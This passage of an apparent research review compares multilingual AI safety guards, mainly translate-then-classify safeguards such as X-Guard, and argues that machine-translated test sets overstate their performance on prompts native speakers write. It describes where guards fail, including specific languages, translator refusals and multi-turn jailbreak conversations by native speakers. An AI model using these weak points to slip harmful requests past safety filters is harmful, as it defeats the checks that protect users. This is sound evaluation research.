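For the main test, Upadhayay and Behzadan translated 500 responses from the same unrestricted Llama model into the same languages, which gave 65,086 non-English items. They name Google Cloud Translation as the source of the training data but do not name the system that translated the test. They most likely used Google for the test too, since they discuss their reliance on it as a limitation and mention no other system.

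Besides translation, the test and training data share the language model that wrote the responses and the jury of five automated judges that labelled them. The jury counted a text as unsafe if at least two judges did, and no human annotators checked its decisions. X-Guard's 97.2% accuracy in English therefore partly measures how well it learned to reproduce this jury's labels for this model's writing.

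X-Guard's accuracy across the languages other than English was only 70.4%, while a guard that labelled everything unsafe would have reached 54.7%. Accuracy ranged from 85.0% in Hindi to 50.6% in Yiddish. X-Guard missed 4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones in English, compared with 35% and 23% in the other languages.

A circular test can still produce a low score, because the shared translation system may translate badly. Circularity raises the score above what the same safeguard would get on the same requests in speakers' own wording, but both scores may be low. Suppose X-Guard catches 96% of unsafe texts that come through translation intact, as it does in English, and 30% of garbled ones, as in the invented examples earlier. A recall of 65% would then mean that about 53% of the test texts came through intact. If only 40% of speakers' own texts did, recall in use would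 be 56%, nine points below the test result.

Machine-translated test prompts could also make a guard score lower than it would on native prompts. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to translation failures, and they blame their own translator, which had to learn many new languages from limited data. But errors in translating the test prompts into Yiddish would also lower the score, and prompts written by Yiddish speakers would not contain those errors.

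A comparison with Llama Guard 3 suggests that any benefit X-Guard got from its experience with Google's wording was modest, and that its translation errors outweighed it. Upadhayay and Behzadan ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 on the same test in seven languages that it officially supports. X-Guard scored higher in four of them, including Hindi (85.0% to 72.8%) and Thai (81.0% to 75.0%), but much lower in French (70.4% to 87.2%) and also lower in Spanish and Italian. Llama Guard 3 averaged 79.3% and X-Guard 77.8%, although X-Guard had been almost five points better in English.

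Errors can also begin before translation. X-Guard uses a software library to identify the language of each part of a message, then translates the parts separately. This probably helped on a test of 100 prompts that each mixed several languages, where X-Guard classified 83% correctly and Llama Guard 3 62%. In one published example, however, the library labels a Maithili passage as Hindi. If it mistook a message in Latin letters or mixed language for English, X-Guard would not translate it, and a test made of standard machine-translated text would rarely reveal this error.

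### X-Guard on prompts that speakers wrote

The general subset of the Southeast Asian benchmark began as Google Translate output that bilingual speakers then edited, so it should retain some of the wording that X-Guard's translator had learned to reverse. The prompts that speakers wrote themselves should contain less of it. If X-Guard benefits from this overlap, its performance should drop unusually far from English to the regional languages on the speaker-written prompts.

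The table uses published scores to give each guard's loss in AUPRC points from English to the average of the seven regional languages. The last column is the difference in differences, which is X-Guard's extra loss on speakers' prompts minus the other guard's extra loss. Because every prompt has an English version, this calculation also removes differences in how hard the two sets are in English.

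| Guard | Loss on post-edited translations | Loss on speakers' prompts | Extra loss on speakers' prompts | X-Guard's extra loss minus this guard's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Guard | 3.3 | 10.9 | +7.6 | – |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3.5 | 1.0 | −2.5 | 10.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3.5 | 1.6 | −1.9 | 9.5 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral 8B | 4.7 | 2.8 | −1.9 | 9.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 8.0 | 9.9 | +1.9 | 5.7 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.8 | 12.3 | +2.5 | 5.1 |
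| LionGuard-2 | 12.9 | 17.3 | +4.4 | 3.2 |
| Google Model Armor | 6.6 | 11.0 | +4.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 2.3 | 16.1 | +13.8 | −6.2 |

Of the 23 other guards and language models in the benchmark, 16 lost less on speakers' prompts than on post-edited ones, and the median extra loss on speakers' prompts was −0.8 points. X-Guard's extra loss of 7.6 points was the second largest, but the difference depends heavily on which system it is compared with. X-Guard's extra loss was about ten points more than Qwen3Guard's and three more than LionGuard-2's, but less than Llama-3.2 3B's. LionGuard-2, a lightweight classifier, and Llama-3.2 3B, a small general language model, both read the prompts without translating them. Google Model Armor is a less certain comparison because it is a commercial service and the benchmark paper does not describe how it works.

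Two of these three counterexamples weaken after adjusting for chance. Random guessing would score about 58 on the general subset and 50 on the speakers' prompts. X-Guard scored 84.0 and 97.0 in English, which is 26 and 47 points above chance. It lost 13% of that margin on post-edited prompts and 23% on speakers' prompts. LionGuard-2 lost 47% and 38%, and Model Armor lost 32% and 30%, so neither did worse on speakers' prompts by this measure.

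Llama-3.2 3B is still an exception, at 20% and 62%. Its size may be relevant, since X-Guard's guard model also has about three billion parameters. A small model may handle common threats in a foreign language but fail on less familiar subjects, even when no translation is involved.

#### Losses in each language

Thai, Tagalog and Burmese account for almost nine tenths of X-Guard's extra loss on native prompts, so the extra loss is not a general feature of those prompts. The table again shows the loss relative to English in AUPRC points.

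| Language | X-Guard, post-edited | X-Guard, speakers' prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B, post-edited | Llama Guard 3 8B, speakers' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 1.0 | 13.0 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| Indonesian | 3.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Malay | 2.4 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Tagalog | 15.2 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Tamil | 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Thai | 1.7 | 19.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Vietnamese | −1.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

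Script does not explain the pattern. Tagalog uses Latin letters and had the largest loss, while Tamil has its own script and lost little. Local names alone do not explain it either, because the Indonesian and Vietnamese prompts also contain them.

The Thai results show most clearly how a translated test could mislead a developer. X-Guard's accuracy in Thai on its makers' test was well above its average, and it lost less than two points on post-edited Thai but 19 on Thai that speakers wrote. Llama Guard 4 and LionGuard-2 also lost much more on speakers' Thai than on post-edited Thai (11.3 points against 3.1, and 17.1 against 8.5). The speakers' prompts are evidently hard for some guards that do not use a separate translator.

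#### What the losses mean for missed prompts

AUPRC does not show how many harmful prompts a guard misses at a given threshold. Tasawong and colleagues also published F1 scores and false alarm rates at a fixed threshold, from which one can calculate recall.

| Recall at the fixed threshold | English, general subset | Post-edited translations | English, speakers' subset | Speakers' own languages |
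|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Guard | 79% | 63% | 65% | 46% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79% | 69% | 60% | 54% |

By this measure, X-Guard lost 16 points on post-edited prompts and 19 on speakers' prompts, a much smaller gap than the one between 3.3 and 10.9. Llama Guard 3 lost about nine and six, so the difference in differences between the two guards falls from 9.5 points to about seven. In Thai, X-Guard caught roughly 65% of the harmful post-edited prompts and 26% of the harmful speakers' prompts. It caught only 49% of the harmful speakers' prompts in English, so much of the drop from 65% to 26% comes from the prompts' subjects or phrasing rather than the change of language.

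A lower threshold might recover many of these misses. X-Guard's English AUPRC on the speakers' subset was 97.0, so it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones very well even though it missed a third of the harmful ones. Tasawong and colleagues found that two other guards, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3, got their best F1 at a threshold of about 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5. A developer who set the threshold on translated prompts alone could easily choose one that is too high for speakers' prompts.

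#### Whether the translator ran

The benchmark paper lists X-Guard among the guards it tested but does not say whether the test included the translator. Qwen 2.5 can read several languages, so Tasawong and colleagues could have given Thai directly to X-Guard's guard model. If they did, X-Guard's extra loss shows the limits of a small model and has nothing to do with translation.

The scores suggest that the translator did run. PolyGuard's two Qwen-based versions, which read the prompts directly, had their lowest scores on post-edited text in Burmese and Tamil. The larger version scored about 78 in each. X-Guard scored 83 in both, only a point below its English score, although its guard model is less than half the size of the larger PolyGuard version. X-Guard scored lowest in Tagalog. In its makers' own test, its lowest score among these seven languages was also in Filipino, the standard form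 of Tagalog. This evidence is circumstantial because the guards were trained differently. X-Guard's models are public, so anyone could settle the question by running the benchmark with and without the translator.

Even if the translator ran, shared translation is not the only possible reason X-Guard lost little on post-edited prompts. The prompts, once translated back into English, may have resembled its training data. Upadhayay and Behzadan took some of their English training data from the safety collections Aegis and WildGuard, and two thirds of the benchmark's general subset comes from later or related versions of the same collections.

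In the benchmark's third subset, professional translators put requests about local taboos into the regional languages. X-Guard's score fell by 7.4 points from English to these languages, compared with 9.3 for Llama Guard 3 and 9.1 for Qwen3Guard. This is also evidence against the explanation that X-Guard does badly on any text that didn't start as Google's output, since it should then have lost more than the other guards. However, all the scores on this subset are low, so X-Guard's smaller loss may partly reflect its lower English score (42.5, against 56.7 and 55.0).

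### Guards trained on translated examples

SEALGuard is an obvious one to check among guards whose only link to machine translation is their training data. Shan and colleagues trained and tested it on Google's translations. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) uses the same translated benchmark but leaves SEALGuard out of its main comparison. That comparison therefore has no score on edited or natively written prompts to set against SEALGuard's F1 of 98%, and these results don't show how close to 98% it would score on such prompts.

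The comparison includes PolyGuard, which was trained mostly on machine-translated text. The table shows how far AUPRC falls, in points, from its English level on three kinds of prompt. The raw translations come from SEALSBench.

| Guard | Raw Google translations | Post-edited translations | Speakers' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Ministral 8B | 16.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
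| ShieldGemma 9B | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| SEA-Guard-12B | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

PolyGuard did worst of the five guards on the raw translations. We would expect the opposite if training on machine translation gave a guard a large advantage on machine-translated tests. Its score in the regional languages was 80.8 on raw translations, 88.3 on post-edited ones and 95.5 on speakers' prompts. A developer who tested only on the raw translations would have greatly underestimated how well PolyGuard separates speakers' harmful prompts from their harmless ones.

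The three sets contain different prompts, so this does not show that editing the translations made them easier. SEALSBench also includes languages, such as Lao, that are missing from the other two sets, which may explain part of PolyGuard's loss. Some of the English prompts may also have been in PolyGuard's training data, since SEALSBench comes from WildGuardMix, a widely used collection. That would raise PolyGuard's English score and make the loss look larger.

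Small differences in the table mean little, because scores changed between the two papers by Tasawong and colleagues. Qwen3Guard 8B, for instance, scored 96.3 on the English versions of the speakers' prompts in the benchmark paper and 98.7 in *SEA-Guard*. A 2.4-point change is too small to explain PolyGuard's drop in score on raw translations.

Thai allows a narrower check because it is the only one of the seven regional languages in PolyGuard's benchmark and presumably in its training data. Results for the three versions of PolyGuard were mixed. The Ministral-based version lost 3.6 points on post-edited Thai and 6.1 on speakers' Thai, and the smallest version lost 5.6 and 9.4. Both fit the idea that translated training helps most on translated tests. But the larger Qwen-based version lost 4.5 points on post-edited Thai and 1.3 on speakers' Thai, and several guards without PolyGuard's training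 also did worse on speakers' Thai.

Training PolyGuard on real conversations between people and chatbots, as well as on translated examples, may have limited its dependence on translationese. Measuring this effect would require training otherwise identical guards on translated examples only, on real conversations only, and on both, then comparing them on post-edited and natively written prompts.

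#### SEA-Guard and training without translation

SEA-Guard's makers had a language model trained for Southeast Asia write prompts in each regional language instead of translating English safety data. The model followed guidelines on a local topic and adopted an invented local persona. They also used language models to label the prompts and check that each one fitted the intended country. They removed examples that a simple classifier could label confidently from their words alone, which left about 870,000 per language. This filtering could also help with translationese, because it discourages a guard from relying on superficial wording.

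Thirty-two native speakers reviewed 100 samples each and rated about 80% as high quality and 8% as poor in both writing and labelling. Most of the poor samples were in Burmese, and some were poor because the model had mixed in Thai or English. Text that a model writes directly in a language can therefore have flaws of its own, and a test set from the same model might share them.

SEA-Guard-12B scored 99.0 on speakers' prompts in the regional languages, but Qwen3Guard 8B reached 98.0 without this regional training. SEA-Guard's lead was much larger on requests about local taboos, where it scored 61.7, Qwen3Guard 47.6 and PolyGuard-Ministral 41.1. PolyGuard scored 95.5 on the speakers' prompts, which are also about local culture, so Tasawong and colleagues' conclusion that guards trained on translated data perform poorly on cultural content is too broad. On the taboo requests, PolyGuard scored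 only 49.9 even in English, so much of its weakness there probably comes from not knowing or applying local norms, which better translation would not fix.

The experiment also changed several things at once. SEA-Guard used base models that were already strong in Southeast Asian languages and a very large training set, and its team had also built the benchmark. In preliminary experiments, adding general safety data improved results on general tests but lowered them on cultural ones. A developer who tracked only translated general tests would have seen that change as an improvement.

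## Translate-then-classify on toxic comments that people wrote

A pivot safeguard may work well on what speakers write even if translated tests exaggerate its performance. The best evidence that it can comes from *Translate, then Detect*, by Bell, Sánchez and colleagues at Meta and two universities. They avoided translated test items, using only datasets of comments that people had written and labelled and rejecting any with model-generated text. Ten datasets in 17 languages qualified. They include social media posts and comments from Wikimedia discussion pages, and range in size from 500 comments in Hebrew to 21,000 in Portuguese.

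### The pipelines

Bell and colleagues compared three ways to decide whether a comment is toxic: running a classifier on the original, running a classifier on an English translation, and having a language model judge either version. The translators were GPT-4o, two small language models (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B), Meta's dedicated translation system NLLB, and a version of Llama that the team tuned for translation. The eight classifiers were freely available and much smaller than guard models such as PolyGuard, and none had been trained on translated text.

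The comparison depends heavily on how a direct classifier was trained. Some were trained on the training portion of the dataset that supplied the test, an advantage few developers can count on. Others were trained on different data, such as posts from another website or in another language. A developer with no labelled comments in a language can use only the second kind, so Bell and colleagues treat it as the main rival to translation.

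They scored the classifiers by AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. A developer also has to choose a threshold, and cannot check whether it suits Thai without labelled Thai comments.

### Results by language

The table shows the best AUC for each approach. The languages are in order of how many documents they have in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text.

| Language | Documents (millions) | Direct, trained on other data | Direct, trained on matching data | Translate, then classify |
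|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.3 | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Kannada | 2.3 | 0.42 | – | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 2.8 | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |
| Malayalam | 3.4 | 0.38 | – | 0.45 |
| Tamil | 5.5 | 0.42 | – | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | 13.6 | 0.44 | – | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 20.6 | 0.46 | – | 0.44 |
| Thai | 35.9 | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Ukrainian | 47.6 | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 57.8 | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Turkish | 88.8 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
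| Portuguese | 189.9 | 0.69 | – | 0.79 |
| Italian | 219.1 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| French | 332.6 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | 405.6 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| German | 427.7 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 605.5 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The best translating pipeline beat the best classifier trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages. In Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew, their scores were equal to two decimal places. When Bell and colleagues used the same multilingual classifier for both approaches, translation still scored higher in 12 languages, all but those three and Spanish.

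Translate-then-classify did better than classifiers trained on matching data in three of seven languages (Amharic, German and Turkish). It was level with them in French and Italian, just behind in Spanish and clearly behind only in Russian. This is a good result for a method that needs no labelled data in the language being classified. However, the Amharic score of 0.99 needs checking, because it came from an eight-billion-parameter translator working in the language with the least web text, and hate speech labels are rarely clear enough to allow near-perfect agreement.

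#### Scores below chance

In six languages, both approaches scored below 0.5, which means they tended to rate harmless comments as more toxic than toxic ones. Chance might explain this for Hebrew, which has 500 comments, but not for the five Indian languages, which have more than 5,000 each. The comments in those five languages come from a single dataset, so a labeling fault, such as swapping toxic and harmless, is a plausible cause. Bell and colleagues do not discuss the problem.

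If the Malayalam labels are reversed, correcting them would also change which approach scores higher. The direct classifier's score would go from 0.38 to 0.62, and the translating pipeline's from 0.45 to 0.55. Other translating pipelines might then do better, since this one was selected for its high score under the faulty labels. The data therefore cannot show whether translation helps in Malayalam.

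Four of translation's 13 wins are in languages where both pipelines did worse than guessing. Without the six doubtful languages, translation wins in nine of the remaining ten, and the average AUC rises from 0.75 to about 0.86. The result is still strong, but it covers no language with fewer than 35 million documents.

### Language resources and translation quality

To see when translation helps most, Bell and colleagues used the same English classifier for all translated comments and the same multilingual classifier for all untranslated ones. They compared the gain from translation with the amount of web text in each of 12 languages. The gain was larger in languages with more web text for all four original translators, and it depended most on the amount of text when the translator was NLLB.

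If this pattern holds, a pivot safeguard is weakest where developers have the fewest alternatives, because translation systems tend to do poorly on languages that lack labelled comments. Bell and colleagues warn that relying on translation could widen the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages.

However, the six languages with the least text in this analysis are the six with scores below chance. If their labels were reversed, every loss from translation would become a gain of the same size. Among the ten languages with usable scores in the table, the gain from translation does not clearly rise with resources. Translation added 0.21 in both Turkish and Ukrainian but only 0.03 in Spanish, where the direct classifier was already good. The table's figures use the best pipelines instead of fixed ones, so they do not disprove the pattern, but little evidence for it remains.

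The gain also increased with translation quality, as expected if classifiers do better when translation preserves the meaning. That analysis covered two translators and seven languages, including Hindi, which has the label problem. It estimated quality with an automatic measure on general text, not on the toxic comments. A translator could do well on ordinary sentences and still mistranslate insults, so a developer shouldn't use a general quality score to predict how well a pivot will work.

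The same doubts apply to the comparison with language models as judges. Llama judged translated comments more accurately than originals in six of seven low-resource languages, and a conventional classifier applied to the translations beat Llama in six of seven. If these are the seven languages with the least text, six of them have the doubtful labels.

Later summaries omit these limits. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites the Meta study as showing that translation "always" does better in most low-resource languages. In the Meta study, translation did better in most of the languages tested, and the evidence is least reliable for the languages with the least text.

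### When the translator refuses

When a safety-trained translator refuses to translate a toxic comment and the safeguard does not detect the refusal, the guard model receives that polite English refusal instead of the comment and will probably label it harmless. The safeguard might then let through the most openly abusive messages in particular.

Bell and colleagues used an automatic detector to count refusals by Llama 3.1 8B. Thai had by far the highest refusal rate, on a chart whose axis runs to 20%. The rate was at most about 5% for eight languages, including Hindi, Spanish and German, and at most about 0.3% for the other eight, which include Amharic, Tamil and several languages with little web text. Llama may have refused less often in those languages because it handled them too poorly to detect abuse, in which case a low refusal rate doesn't indicate good translation.

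The detector's reliability varied by language. When people checked small samples of the refusals it had flagged, all were genuine in Thai and German, but only 75% in Malayalam, 70% in Ukrainian and 40% in Arabic.

Tuning Llama on translation examples reduced refusals in every language, and the tuned model translated every comment in the checked samples. AUC rose in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with more text. A developer can therefore remove most refusals by tuning, but should still check whether detection improves.

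Refusals also depend on the language pair and possibly on the instructions. *MultiSlav* (2025), a study of translation between Slavic languages, found that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of translations in a general test set and Google's PaLM-2 for 0.12%. One English sentence about an exploding apartment was translated into Polish, but the Czech translation triggered the content filter. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five language models translate posts from Urdu hate speech and emotion datasets into English and recorded only 29 refusals in about 22,800 translations. Two of the refusals came from Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that often refused Thai. They instructed each model to act as a professional translator and not to soften the text, which may have reduced refusals.

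A translated test can hide this weakness. If a tester uses a safety-trained model to translate harmful English prompts, the prompts it refuses never enter the test set. A pivot safeguard that uses the same model is then tested mostly on prompts that the model did not refuse to translate, whereas prompts written by speakers of the language have not been filtered this way. The test would understate how often the model refuses, though not necessarily by much, because a model may refuse to translate a prompt in one direction but not the other.

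A safeguard can treat each refusal as an alarm, but this causes false alarms on harmless messages about crime or violence. A developer could also use a dedicated translation system such as NLLB, but it did not produce the best score in any of the 17 languages.

### Choosing the pipeline afterwards

Bell and colleagues picked the best pipeline for each language after seeing the scores, which favours the approach with more options. Five translators and four classifiers that work on English make 20 combinations, while several languages had only one direct classifier trained on other data. Their comparison with a fixed classifier reduces this advantage, but they still picked the best translator for each language.

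Picking the highest score by luck is a small part of the problem. On several thousand comments, the best of 20 equally good pipelines would gain only about 0.01 or 0.02 AUC by chance. That could explain the narrow win over the matching German classifier, but not gains of 0.10 to 0.21 elsewhere.

Developers without labelled data also cannot tell which combination is best for their language. In this study, choosing GPT-4o as the translator would usually have worked, because it was the translator in the best pipeline for nine of the 11 languages with scores above chance.

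#### Better direct classifiers

The direct classifiers in the study were small models, and newer ones are stronger. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems on hate speech cases that native-speaking experts wrote or validated in 11 languages. The systems had to rank hateful statements without slurs or insults above harmless look-alikes, such as replies that quote hate to condemn it. A toxicity classifier from the TextDetox project, which also supplied one of the classifiers in the Meta study, scored an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.64. The guard model Qwen3Guard 8B scored 0.77 to 0.84 in nine languages, but 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin letters.

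The toxicity classifier scored lowest in English, so translating these cases into English would probably help it little. Qwen3Guard scored 0.84 in English, so a good translator might help it considerably in Arabic and romanized Hindi but only slightly in German, where it already scored 0.78. Sabadin and colleagues did not test translation, and they used the guard models, which are meant to judge requests to a chatbot, for a different purpose.

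Direct classifiers have also reached languages that previously had none. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes OmniTOX, a toxicity classifier for 1,600 languages. After training on only English and Spanish, it had a mean AUC of 0.82 across 30 languages. This is close to translation's average of 0.86 in the ten languages with usable scores, but the test sets differ, so the figures don't show which approach is better. Even so, the result makes OmniTOX a serious alternative to translation for developers without labelled data.

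### Other studies of text that people wrote

No later study repeats the Meta comparison. The closest is the Urdu study, in which five models each labelled posts as hateful, offensive or normal, first in their original form and then in the model's own English translation. The share of posts whose label changed ranged from 15.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 31.6% (Qwen 2.5). Each model flagged some posts only in English, from 2.4% to 9.9% depending on the model.

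Kara-Isitt and colleagues call this last group "missed in Urdu", which assumes that the English label was right. They did not check either label against the datasets' human annotations, so some of these posts may be false alarms caused by translation. Their measure also covers changes in only one direction. GPT-4o's label changed for 18.0% of posts, but only 2.4% were flagged in English alone. The other 15.6% were either flagged only in the original or moved between "hateful" and "offensive". Translation may therefore have made GPT-4o miss more harmful posts than it helped catch.

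The study gives clearer evidence that the choice of translator matters. On a sample of 125 posts, three models changed 12.0% to 15.2% of their labels when given Google's translations, and 19.2% to 24.8% when given NLLB's. A company that replaces the translator in a pivot safeguard should test the whole safeguard again, even if the guard model stays the same.

Studies that did measure performance disagree. *Is Hate Lost in Translation?* (2024) found that GPT became visibly worse at detecting hate speech about LGBTQIA+ people once the text was translated into English. But Kara-Isitt and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dey and colleagues in which translating first worked better for three South Asian languages. Translation may hurt detection partly because it softens abuse. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) traced 61 of GPT-3.5's errors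 on Spanish posts to regional slang and idioms, which Google Translate had often softened. A machine-translated test set would contain few such expressions.

### From comments to requests

The Meta study measures performance only on native text. Measuring how far a translated test overstates that performance would also require a translated set. Translating labelled English comments into each language would provide one, and the same pipelines could be run on it. The direct classifiers would then provide the comparison for a difference-in-differences test.

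Its results may also not carry over to requests made to a chatbot. A comment is often toxic because of its words, such as a slur or an insult, which a translator can soften or miss. A request for help with a crime can use polite, ordinary language, and the names of a weapon or a drug may translate easily, so translation might damage requests less than comments. But a toxicity classifier that looks for abusive language would miss a polite request even in perfect English. A pivot safeguard for a chatbot therefore needs a different guard model, and its results could be better or worse.

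Recent work on requests has not filled this gap. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that approve or block the actions of AI agents, changing only the language of the user's instruction. Among guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the share of decisions that changed beyond ordinary noise rose from 1.5 points in French to 4.4 in Amharic. The error rates of the strongest commercial guards changed by at most about one point, so translation could improve them little on this test. None of the guards translated the instruction first, and adding that step would make the test circular because a language model had translated the instructions from English.

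X-Guard's results on prompts by Southeast Asian speakers come closer, but only if X-Guard used its translator in that test. A stronger test could use the real multilingual chatbot conversations that Kumar and colleagues included in PolyGuard's training data. These are already labeled, so a tester could choose a guard model not trained on them, run it on the original messages and on their English translations, and compare how many harmful requests it catches and how many false alarms it raises in each case.

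## What native speakers and automatic checks find in translated prompts

A translated safety prompt is useful only if it makes the same request as the English prompt. Speakers of the language can check this by reading the translation. Testers who cannot find speakers rely on back-translation, a second translator, or a language model judge. Each method misses some errors, and filtering prompts by back-translation can make a test of a pivot safeguard more circular.

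### Separating a bad translation from a hard language

When a chatbot gives harmful help in response to a Bengali prompt, the cause may be the chatbot, the request, the language or the translation. Zhang, Patel and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), using MultiJail's human-translated prompts. They tested 61 configurations of 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, with most models run at several randomness settings. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, and GPT-5.2 judged the 1.9 million responses.

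Their method comes from educational testing, where statisticians estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the models are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a safe response is a correct answer:

probability of a safe response = σ(*a* × [(model's safety + its adjustment for the language) − (prompt's difficulty + language's difficulty + gap)])

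The function σ converts any number into a probability, and *a* measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The prompt's difficulty comes from the English results, and the language's difficulty applies to every prompt in that language. The gap is the difficulty that remains for one prompt in one language after accounting for both. For example, if models almost always refuse a request in English and do only slightly worse in Bengali overall, but often comply with the Bengali version of this request, that version has a large gap.

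Either a higher language difficulty or a larger gap for every prompt would fit the data equally well, so Zhang and colleagues chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages as fixed points and held their gaps close to zero. They also used a statistical assumption that shrinks most of the other gaps unless the data clearly support them.

Translations that scored higher on automatic measures of quality had slightly smaller gaps. The correlation was about −0.10, so measured quality accounts for about 1% of the variation in the gap (the correlation squared). The correlation with native speakers' ratings was weaker, at −0.01.

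### Native ratings of MultiJail

Some of the translations were flawed, even though the average effect was low. One native speaker each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated all 315 translations in their language from 1 to 5. They rated 40 of the 945 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, or 11% in all. Zhang and colleagues call this unexpected for a dataset whose makers describe it as natively translated. Other researchers have since relied on that reputation. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, describes the prompts as manually verified by native speakers, although Deng and colleagues reported a separate check of only a sample.

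The 11% may be a little high, because raters had instructions to choose the lower score when unsure and to mark down translations that were too formal. It also covers only three languages. Nobody rated the translations in Javanese or Swahili, which had the largest shares of prompts (44% and 34%) that were harder than predicted from the English results and the language's general difficulty.

Six of the 40 poor translations were among the 50 largest gaps in the rated languages, compared with about two expected by chance. In Bengali, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car" and "drugs" became "medicine". In both Bengali and Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became a question about drinking it.

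The softer prompts produced less safe results. Models' responses to the Bengali car prompt counted as safe only 43% of the time. Some of the other responses may have been ordinary help, but the judge's scale had no grade for a harmless answer to a harmless question. It ran from a refusal to a full violation, with a separate code for invalid answers. These items may therefore partly measure the loss of harm in translation rather than a failure of safety training.

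A few such items account for most of the average effect. The 40 poor translations had a mean gap of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones. The six mistranslations contribute almost nine tenths of the poor group's total, and the other 34 average only 0.08. This concentration explains how translation quality can matter little across the benchmark and still ruin individual prompts. It does not prove that the other errors were harmless, because leaving out the largest values lowers any average.

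Even for the car prompt, mistranslation does not fully explain the gap. The gap was 7.9 in Thai, close to the 8.2 in Bengali, although the Thai speaker did not rate the translation as poor. Models may have learned to refuse the English term "hot-wire" more reliably than its equivalents in other languages.

#### Perfect translations with large gaps

Native speakers also examined 30 translations that had both a perfect rating and one of the 50 largest gaps. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some prompts referred to American institutions such as the FBI or to Social Security numbers. In five of the 12, the speaker found that the translation was accurate but sounded less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than the English.

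These mismatches could plausibly cause large gaps, but 12 of 30 is hard to interpret without a comparison group. MultiJail contains many American references, so speakers might have found as many mismatches among perfect translations with small gaps. Zhang and colleagues also treat the explanation as unconfirmed because the sample was small.

Some prompts had doubtful harmful labels even before translation. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as benign or mostly open to a benign reading. In one, the writer asks how to stop criminals from using their credit card details. A guard that labels this prompt safe will be marked wrong in every language, however good the translation.

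### What these gaps mean for a pivot safeguard

The models in this study read the translated prompts directly, while a pivot safeguard reads a back-translation, so the same defects can affect it differently. For example, the Bengali car prompt would count as a miss if the back-translator translated it literally as "warm a car", and as a success if it restored "hot-wire". The size of the gap for a chatbot that reads Bengali does not predict which will happen.

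Cultural mismatches probably hurt a pivot less. A Social Security number may be an unfamiliar idea in Bengali, but back-translation returns it to the language in which the guard learned it. The pivot's score on a translated test therefore includes credit for handling American content. A Bengali speaker looking for someone's private data would more likely name a local identity document, which the guard may not recognize.

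Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that unnatural translated wording explained their results. They argue that if translation made prompts generally harder to handle safely, models should have done worse outside English. But English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 Grok ones. This is good evidence against a uniform effect on chatbots. However, it compares translations with their English originals rather than with what speakers would write, so it doesn't measure the shared-translation effect.

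A tester could still use the 945 ratings to study pivots by comparing a pivot safeguard's recall on good and poor translations. If recall were nearly as high on the prompts that a native speaker had found unintelligible, the back-translator would probably be recovering English wording that the speaker could not.

### Native speakers and machine-translated conversations

Besides single prompts, Marx and Dunaiski tested conversations that spread the harmful purpose over several messages. In the automated condition, they sent models a fixed script, either in the original English or in Google's translation. In the human condition, native speakers corrected the machine-translated opening message and then continued the conversation for up to ten messages, adapting to the model's replies.

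The average harmful response rate rose from 59.8% with the scripts to 75.8% with people. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in low-resource languages. Their English results can test this explanation, because the English speakers had no translation to correct.

| Language | Fixed script | Native speakers | Gain in points | Gain minus the English gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
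| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 | – |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 | +4.7 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 | −2.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 | −3.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 | −14.3 |

The rate rose by 15.3 points in English and by an average of 11.5 points in the four African languages. Human adaptation explains the results better than translation quality does. The largest gain was in Afrikaans, where Google's translations had the highest quality scores. If better translation had caused the increase, the gains should have been largest in isiXhosa and isiZulu, where the scores were lowest. Native speakers also didn't narrow the gap between isiXhosa and English, which was 27 points with the scripts and 30 with people.

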